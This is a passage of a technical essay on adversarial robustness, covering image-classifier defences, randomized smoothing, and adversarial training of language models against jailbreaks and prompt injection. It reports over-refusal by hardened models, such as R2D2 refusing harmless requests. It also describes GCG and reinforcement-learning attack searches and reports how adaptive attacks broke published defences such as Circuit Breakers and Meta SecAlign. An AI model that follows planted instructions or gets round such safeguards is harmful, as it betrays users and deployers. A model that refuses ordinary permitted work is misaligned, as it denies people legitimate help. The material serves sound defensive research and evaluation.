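| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

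TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy over Mądry and colleagues' model but lost about two points of clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' model has higher robust and clean accuracy than either, so the trade-off isn't fixed. Much of the improvement since 2019 came from more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

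After years of stronger attacks, the measured robustness of Mądry and colleagues' model is less than two points below what they reported. Most of the defences that Croce and Hein tested lost some of their claimed robustness, and several lost nearly all of it. Training directly on a strong attack seems to produce modest but lasting robustness.

Results are worse on harder tasks. According to RobustBench, the best model on CIFAR-100 is 75.22% accurate on unaltered images and 42.66% accurate under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet model with 79.7% and 62.3% accuracy respectively, but the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-100.

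Even AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. A method called MeanSparse adds an extra operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished model. The modified model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a new record, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the extra operation, slightly less than the original model. *VanillaBench* still describes it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the first figure. The organisers anticipated this problem, and their paper describing the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks so that developers don't merely learn to beat AutoAttack.

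Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness to small bounded changes as a "toy" problem still largely unsolved after a decade of research.

### Why more computing may not be enough

To see whether larger models would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

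loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large they get. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are.

With perfect images and unlimited computing, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at around 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, which the researchers estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors that developers use for training. Their own record-setting model took a little over 10²¹. The prediction extrapolates far from one family of networks, and a better training method could make it obsolete, but it is a good reason not to expect scale alone to fix the problem.

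To compare the model with people, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers concluded that some attacks change what an image shows. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now appeared to show something else. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

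The match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is less impressive than it looks. The three people tested had all co-written the study, and the attacks targeted the model, not them. Judging by the averages, they also got more than a tenth of the same images wrong before any attack, so some of the human error has nothing to do with attackers. I still accept the narrower finding that a score of 100% on this benchmark is impossible, and that a model at 74% is closer to human performance than it appears.

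Similar scores don't mean that hardened models classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. This is weak evidence against the classifiers because it largely follows from the design. Whenever one classifier in a pair agrees with a person, the other has to disagree.

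A better test used 17 other hardened models that had not been used to create the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Training had made the models stable against small changes to ordinary photos, but their judgements still differed from people's on images of a different kind.

### Randomized smoothing

Robust accuracy on a leaderboard is only an upper limit, whereas randomized smoothing gives a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up, no change with a Euclidean length below this radius can alter the result:

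radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee covers every attack within that distance, including attacks that use the model's weights.

A radius of 0.64 is small in practice. The standard benchmark attack on CIFAR-10 can change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, for a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, so the radius doesn't cover it. If every value changes by the same amount, the radius allows about 3/255 per value on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5/255 on a typical ImageNet input, which has about 150,000 values.

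More noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because it also makes the images harder to classify. If doubling σ to 1.0 lowered pA to 0.7 and raised pB to 0.3, the radius would fall to 0.52. A σ of 0.5 is half the brightness range, so the developer has to train the classifier on noisy images and usually accept lower accuracy on clean ones.

Other ways of proving robustness also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 32.64%, so the proven figure is at most 0.4 percentage points below the true robust accuracy. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

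The smoothing guarantee also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it is correct. It applies within a Euclidean radius, so it doesn't cover a rotation or a sticker that changes the image by more than that. The system has to estimate pA by sampling, which leaves a small chance that the stated radius is too large. If a deployer wants 99.9% confidence and all the noisy copies get the same answer, then with σ = 0.5 it can claim a radius of about 0.75 from 100 copies or 1.23 from 1,000. The classifier has to run once per copy for each image.

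The developer can't build this protection into the weights, because the deployer has to add the noise and count the votes every time it uses the model. The deployer also has to recalculate the radius if it changes the model, even by rounding the weights. A deployer that runs the classifier only once per image to save money has no guarantee.

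## Training a language model against hostile prompts

Language models are more difficult to harden than image classifiers because text can't be changed in small, measurable steps and a prompt has no single correct answer. Researchers have therefore tried collecting attacks in advance, generating them during training, and altering the model's internal values directly instead of its text input. The better methods stop most of the attacks their own designers tried, but they usually make the model somewhat less useful.

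### Why the image recipe needs changing

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can change a pixel from 120 to 122, but no token is a small step away from "cat". The model does convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient gives the most harmful direction in which to change those numbers. But a small move in that direction usually ends at a point that matches no token. The attacker has to search through real tokens instead, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20.

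The usual search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and improves the suffix by swapping tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, tries several hundred and keeps the one that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by complying. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. That is far too slow to repeat for every training example.

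Because a hostile prompt can be any text, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which keeps an image model's answer stable when the input changes slightly, instead restricts what a language model will output at all. A model that refused every request would meet this goal perfectly, so each method needs some way to keep the model useful.

Attack success rates are hard to compare between papers that judge success differently. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours and counts an attack as successful if the model clearly attempts the behaviour, even if the code it writes has errors. Its judge is a language model that agreed with people on 93.2% of a set of test answers, while an older method that mainly looks for refusal phrases agreed with them on only 69.9%. With judges of that older kind, the length of the answer being judged could change the attack success rate by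 up to 30%.

### Fine-tuning on collected attacks

The simplest approach is to collect hostile prompts, write the right response to each and fine-tune the model on the pairs. If x′ is a collected attack and r is the desired response, usually a refusal, the loss is

−log f_θ(r | x′)

where f_θ(r | x′) is the probability the model gives to r after reading x′. The developer normally mixes in ordinary conversations. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a fixed set of harmful prompts and got poor results. Nobody updated the prompts as the model learned, so it only had to handle the ones in the set.

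Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had already tried using people to keep the attacks up to date. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe a language model that continued stories and a classifier that had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, some using a tool that suggested which words to change. The team then trained the classifier on those passages and asked the contractors to find more.

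Before this training, a contractor took 20 minutes on average to fool the classifier, or 13 with the tool. Afterwards, it took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. But at 26 minutes each, a person using the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

Redwood's first public account was more positive than its later one, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). In the later account, the team wrote that it had wanted a system that never let through an injury that it could detect, and had fallen well short. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had neither lowered the failure rate in random samples nor removed the most blatant mistakes. The team didn't conclude that the approach can't work, because poor choices in its training process could explain the result.

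Later training can also weaken the resistance to attack that a model gains from fine-tuning. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate against successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% within the budget. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failed attempt. The versions from the next two stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, were easier to attack. A developer therefore needs to test the final version, since results from an earlier stage may overstate its resistance.

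The gains can also be uneven across types of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that reinforcement learning aimed at safety made attacks harder to carry out, with the largest effect on requests about expert advice and disinformation. A deployer concerned about another kind of harm could get much less protection than the average.

### Optimising attacks inside the training loop

Mazeika and colleagues brought GCG into training with a method called R2D2. They avoided most of the cost by improving old attacks instead of starting each one from nothing:

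1. Keep a pool of 180 attacks, each with the opening of the harmful answer it is meant to produce.
2. At each training step, take eight attacks from the pool and run five rounds of GCG on them against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to resist the improved attacks.
4. Every 50 steps, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For an attack x′, a harmful opening t and a fixed refusal r, the weight update lowers

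−log(1 − f_θ(t | x′)) − log f_θ(r | x′) + the ordinary loss on harmless conversations

The first term makes the harmful opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is meant to stop the model from refusing everything.

The run took 500 steps and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Building one attack takes 20 minutes, so building eight new attacks for every step would have taken over 1,300 processor-hours, not counting training.

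GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. R2D2 also resisted every attack better than Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar fine-tuning but wasn't trained against attacks. The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, including PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may have to train against several kinds of attack to get general robustness.

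### Attacking the embeddings

An attack takes much less compute if it doesn't have to be real text. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) change the prompt's embeddings directly, so the attacked prompt doesn't correspond to anything a user could type. Their procedure is almost the same as PGD on images. They take ten small steps that make the harmful answer more likely, and keep the change to each token's embedding within a distance ε. For most of their models, ε was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding.

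The first method, CAT, uses roughly the same three-part loss as R2D2. It also stops rewarding the model for making a harmful answer less likely once that answer is unlikely enough. Without this cutoff, the model tended to concentrate on lowering that likelihood and stop answering harmless requests. About seven in eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model f_θ with the original f₀ and minimises

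(h − 1/(2β))², where h = log[f_θ(r | x + δ) / f₀(r | x)] − log[f_θ(t | x + δ) / f₀(t | x)]

Here δ is the change to the embeddings, and h measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer t towards the refusal r. With β = 0.25, the value used for the models below, the target for h is 2. At that target, the odds of a refusal under attack are e², or about 7.4, times the odds in the original model without an attack. The loss rises again if h exceeds 2, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal.

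These are some of the results before and after training, with R2D2 for comparison. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

| Model and method | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 8.14 → 7.39 | 97.5% → 65% | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 8.14 → 7.53 | 97.5% → 90% | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
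| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 5.76 → 4.58 | 100% → 100% | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 6.74 → 5.81 | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.28 → 5.51 | 100% → 99% | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 7.28 → 5.74 | 100% → 42.5% | 75% → 0% | 87.5% → 60% |

(For R2D2 against PAIR, the text of the paper gives 40% and its table 60%.)

Training on prompts that no user could type clearly helped against real ones. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on Gemma without the attacks, the success rate of the GCG attack fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the training attacks account for nearly all of the improvement. But the PAIR attack still succeeded against the hardened Mistral model more than 75% of the time. The effect also varies by model, for reasons nobody has explained well.

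The attack success rates of zero are also uncertain, because Xhonneux and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests. An attack that really works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one test out of 18. In their own table, a different attack, which fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, worked on the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini 17.5% of the time, although they describe that model as completely robust to every attack they ran.

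It isn't obvious why resistance to changed embeddings should carry over to changed words. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain this using a much simplified model with one linear attention layer, which learns a task from examples in its prompt. The theory relates training on shifted embeddings to attacks that alter the last few examples, as a suffix alters the end of a prompt. A working chatbot is far more complex than this model, though the analysis also led to an extra penalty term that improved the training.

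*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that adversarial training can protect a model from suffixes whose length grows with the square of the length used in training. Doubling the length used in training would then roughly quadruple the length the model withstands. The paper also describes MixAT, a method that adds some real-text attacks to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT.

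### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a first part f and a second part g, and change what f passes to g:

min over θ of { sum over examples of [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ] }, with the size of δ at most ε

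Developers who train a model against the internal states that cause failures don't expect attackers to have access to its activations. The idea is that many different inputs cause failures through the same states, so a developer can train against those states without finding the inputs.

To test this, Casper and colleagues kept some kinds of attack out of training. On ImageNet, they used 18 such attacks to compare the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved the trade-off by 68% more than training on altered images did. Most of the models trained on altered images became less robust to the new attacks.

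The text experiment used Redwood's injury data, with passages written by Redwood's contractors as the held-out attacks. Latent training improved the trade-off by only 1.1% more than training on altered embeddings did, so the image result is poor evidence that a language model would gain much. The researchers also found settings in which either kind of adversarial training made a language model more likely to respond to a trojan, a hidden trigger planted through its training data.

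*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, 2024) used an attack that pushes the model's activations towards a particular harmful answer, rather than towards any bad output. Models trained against this attack resisted jailbreaks better than those trained with R2D2, and the training used orders of magnitude less computing.

### Changing the representations

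Another group of methods trains the activations themselves. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues start from examples of the model giving harmful answers. Training changes the activations on those examples until they no longer resemble the original ones, while keeping activations on harmless text where they were. If h₀ stands for the original activations and h_θ for the new ones, the loss is

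a · max(0, cos(h_θ(harmful), h₀(harmful))) + b · ‖h_θ(harmless) − h₀(harmless)‖

where cos measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction, and the weights a and b change during training. The result is a model that tends to produce nonsense when it starts on a harmful answer, whatever prompt got it there.

Zou and colleagues reported that the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, a much smaller loss than with R2D2 or CAT. Later attacks designed specifically for this defence got past it far more often.

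A newer approach pairs a plain harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to have the same activations on both prompts, and a related method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), teaches it to give the same output. Both methods rely on the model already refusing the plain request, since otherwise it has no refusal to copy.

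*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares the two on new harmful requests inside fixed jailbreak templates:

| Model | Before | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |

ACT is clearly better on the two Qwen models. The differences on the other two models could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

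Fixed templates are an easy test because they don't adapt to the defence. The same researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker from scratch against each defended model. They trained it on 15 harmful behaviours and tested it on 85 new ones, which distinguishes a general weakness from a few prompts that happened to work. A developer could also use such an attacker during training, but would need to retrain it as the model changed.

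### Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions

Refusal training does little to protect a bank whose assistant reads an instruction in a payment reference. A request to change an address is harmless in itself, and the model should carry it out when the customer asks, so the model has to learn to tell where an instruction came from.

StruQ, which Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt. Reserved markers divide the two, and a filter removes any copies of the markers from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct response answers only the user. The loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on collected attacks. Hand-written injections hardly ever worked on the resulting models, but optimised suffixes often still did.

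SecAlign, from an overlapping team, pairs each training input with a preferred response and a rejected one. For the bank, the input might be a customer's question about last week's payments, plus a list of transactions with an instruction hidden in one of them. The preferred response lists the payments, and the rejected one follows the hidden instruction. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, much as CAPO does with a refusal and a harmful answer. The team reported attack success rates below 10%, including for attacks more sophisticated than those in training.

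In 2025 the researchers released Meta SecAlign, a set of open-weight models based on Llama that includes one with 70 billion parameters. They reported attack success rates in the low single digits on simulated agent tasks. Deployers can download these models already trained to resist hostile prompts.

However, the protection depends on how the deployer builds its prompts. If the bank's software pastes the transaction list into the same part of the prompt as the customer's question, the model can't distinguish the data from the question. The developer can warn deployers about this in the documentation, but can't fix it by training the model.

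### What the training costs

The most visible drawback of this training is that models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they added "Could you please", apparently because it had learned to refuse the commanding style. Politeness also helped harmful requests, which succeeded 12.5% of the time when phrased politely, although the GCG attack had failed on every request in the same study.

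The usual capability tests missed how often hardened models refuse ordinary questions, because they generally leave out the chat template, the formatting that a deployed chatbot puts around each message. The safety tests include it. With the template applied, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions from MMLU, a standard test, and the Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks refused 217. The original Zephyr refused none. Developers should therefore measure both refusals and capability with the formatting that deployers will use.

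If the hypothetical service that handles a million requests a day refused 308 in every 5,700 ordinary requests, or 5.4%, the added errors would cost about $5,400 a day at ten cents each. If hardening saved $60 on each hostile request, as before, the service would break even at about 90 hostile requests a day.

Models can also give worse answers to the requests they don't refuse. Mazeika and colleagues said that R2D2 preserved general performance, citing its MT-Bench score of 6.0 against 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. But they also called Zephyr the natural comparison, and Xhonneux and colleagues measured Zephyr at 7.28 and R2D2 at 5.74. Xhonneux and colleagues' own method lowered Zephyr's score to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's.

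Adversarial training now takes much less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one weight update at 26 minutes for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for their own methods, though R2D2's batch was four times as large. They put CAPO's total reduction in computation at a factor of 299. That assumes R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps, but the HarmBench paper says 500, which would reduce the factor to about 75. A one-step version of CAPO takes even less computation, and it lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points. One-step training can collapse on images, so a developer who uses it on a language model should also test attacks other than GCG, the only one in that experiment.

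### Whether scale helps

Mazeika and colleagues found no link between model size and robustness within six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI studied how model size affects robustness in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, revised 2025). They used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as detecting spam, so they didn't need a judge to assess the outputs. Without safety training, bigger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, bigger models needed fewer examples to improve but used more computing.

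The team also compared what each side has to spend. Let D be the computing that the developer puts into adversarial training and A the computing that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is roughly a straight line with slope s, so that

A = k · Dˢ

If s is 1, doubling the compute used for defence doubles the compute an attack needs, but if s is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple the defence compute to get the same effect. On the spam task, Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 for every size of Pythia, the family of open models they used, so the attacker has the advantage when both sides increase their compute at the same rate.

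Whether the attacker or the defender is ahead today depends on k and each side's budget as well as on the slope. A spammer, for example, may not be able to afford even a modest attack. Howe and colleagues think the defender might gain the advantage in the long run by making models larger as well as training them for longer. They are extrapolating from classifiers, though, and a chatbot has many more ways to fail than a spam filter.

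### A result from a current commercial model

The methods above were tested mostly on small open models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports results for a leading commercial one. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and OpenAI wants to stop competitors and criminals from doing this with its models' private reasoning, the intermediate steps that users don't see. In an internal test, automated attackers that adapted to the defences recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

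This is an unusually large improvement against attackers who adapt, but OpenAI ran the test on its own model, and the test covers only one attacker goal. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI trained the model to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, but also added classifiers for inputs and outputs and restricted the reuse of reasoning between sessions, models and organisations. The 0.2% rate is for all of these measures together, so the test can't show how much the training contributed.

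This protection would be useless for a model that a developer hands over, because anyone who runs the weights can read the model's reasoning directly.

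## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a hardened model against a list of known attacks, which usually makes it look more robust than it is. The developer fixes the weights first and often publishes how it trained them, and attackers can then look for whatever the training missed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack and adjusts it until it works.

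Suppose the software company that supplies the bank has 50 jailbreaks, at least one of which worked on 30% of harmful requests against its previous model. It trains the new model to refuse them, runs the same 50 again and finds that they now work on 1%. The company has shown that the model learned those 50 prompts, but it knows very little about a 51st that someone with access to the new model writes next month. In the earlier risk notation, the test takes the worst case over 50 members of S instead of all of S.

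### The image defences that failed

Research on image classifiers had the same problem. Athalye and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that several published defences had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks, and that attacks written for each defence could still exploit the underlying weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues broke more defences, even though their designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks.

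In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers now test language models less carefully than they tested image classifiers a decade ago. Most papers on defences either reuse prompts that worked on older models or run a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and tried to break each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers used four kinds of search, all of which propose an attack, score the result, keep what looks promising and try again:

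1. Gradient search was GCG, which the team used against only one defence because it considers gradients unreliable on text.
2. In reinforcement learning, a language model proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and tried again, up to five times in a session. The team ran 32 sessions per example and updated the attacking model's weights to favour what had scored well.
3. In evolutionary search, one model rewrote the best earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
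4. Over 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They planted text in the material that an agent would read, and watched its reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

The table shows the best result from an automated attack against each defence used on its own. Where the team tried several models, the table gives the result for the weakest. Each figure is the share of test cases in which an attack eventually worked, except for Data Sentinel, where it is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task after the attack diverted it from the user's.

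| Defence | Approach | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra wording or markers in the prompt | 99% or more |
| RPO | Optimised wording in the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 99% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 90% |
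| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |

The three trained defences matter most to a developer that hands over weights, because the others depend on what the deployer runs around the model. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with fixed attacks, but attacks using evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers had cut the average attack success rate to 9.8% or less in its designers' tests, but attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on every HarmBench request.

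Meta SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the paper also allows a rare comparison of nearly the same model with and without hardening. These are the results on 80 AgentDojo cases, with no other defence in place:

| Model | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
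| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training cut the fixed attack's success rate by 30 percentage points and the search's by four points. It also more than doubled the median number of queries the search needed in the cases where it succeeded. Nasr and colleagues say Meta SecAlign gives "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries", which is slightly harsh given the extra queries, but 37 queries would fit under most of the query limits in Grosse and colleagues' survey. Meta SecAlign and GPT-5 Mini looked almost equally safe under the fixed attack, but the search's success rates against them differed by 21 points.

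The 12 defences do not include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training, which generate new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that on images, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness. Their results are therefore strong evidence against training on ready-made attacks, but they do not show how much better these three methods would do.

### People against automated search

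The team could compare the contest with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

That comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A developer may therefore learn less from hiring one tester than from running an automated search, and the contest mainly supports using many people with different ideas.

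In a challenge that protected GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Even this low rate matters, because an attacker who can copy a working prompt needs only one.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much effort that took, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also let the attacker see the target's responses and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. An outsider who plants an instruction in a payment reference would normally see neither, and might have to judge success by whether the address changed.

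The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the team tested each one on roughly the tasks its designers had used. Automatic scoring was also unreliable. Against StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence, so the team checked all its attacks by hand.

The team left out systems in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material, because planted text can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most of the scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the paper doesn't prove that every defence fails. The team also skipped AgentDojo's banking tasks, which it considered less realistic for current agents, so the paper has no direct result for an assistant like the invented bank's.

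Some later defences, including activation consistency training and OpenAI's protection against extraction of private reasoning, were tested against adaptive attackers from the start. In both cases the people who built the defence also ran the attack, and the 2020 results on image defences are a reason for caution about such tests.

### A test procedure

Developers have no standard test to follow. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, even in an area where developers have put in a lot of effort. The lessons from broken defences nevertheless suggest a reasonable procedure for a developer about to release a model:

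1. State the threat model before testing starts. For the bank's assistant, one attacker is an outsider who can write payment references, sees no replies and wants to change an address. Another is a logged-in customer who can query the assistant all day. They need separate tests with separate definitions of success.
2. Give the testers the details of the defence. The search broke MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked and 95% of the time once it knew. A developer should assume that real attackers will eventually find out.
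3. Use people as well as automated search, and start each search afresh several times, because results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to spend time attacking their own defence, since they often know best where it is weak.
4. Report success against effort. A developer could give the share of targets broken after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, with the hours and money spent. The team's searches mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which a single percentage would hide.
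5. Check the judge by hand, including a sample of the attempts it marked as failures.
6. Keep some attacks out of training. If the developer retrains the model on whatever broke it, the next test needs new attacks. Nasr and colleagues specifically warn against treating their own attacks as a target to train for.

Developers often do only part of the fifth step. Franco (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three judge models recheck every apparent success. This removes false alarms, but the panel didn't recheck apparent failures, so it couldn't catch successes that the first judge missed.

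An automatic judge that misses successful attacks may be a larger problem than one that counts failed attacks as successes. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) labelled 600 jailbreak attempts by hand and compared the labels with their automatic judge's. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. A developer that relied on such a judge would overestimate its model's safety.

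### What a test without a success proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

The bound is less comforting than it sounds. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who also makes 300 attempts gets through at least once about 95% of the time. Both figures come from the same equation, so a clean test can never rule out an attacker who tries as often as the testers did. The testers have to try far more often:

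| Attempts without a success | Upper bound per attempt | Chance that an attacker at that rate succeeds within 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% |
| 17,500 | 0.017% | 5% |

These bounds rise if the judge misses successful attacks. If it misses 23.6% of them, 300 recorded failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3% per attempt.

This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Neither holds for an adaptive attacker, which learns from each failure. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel, the model refused the early attempts and the scores stayed low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into a precise attack. Applying the formula during the early failures would have given a very low bound for a defence that the attacker later broke.

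Attempts can also be too similar. Three hundred rewordings of one ineffective attack will probably all fail for the same reason, and testers may learn little more from all of them than from the first. After a success, similar attempts create the opposite problem, because the attacker can repeat the prompt that worked and succeed almost every time.

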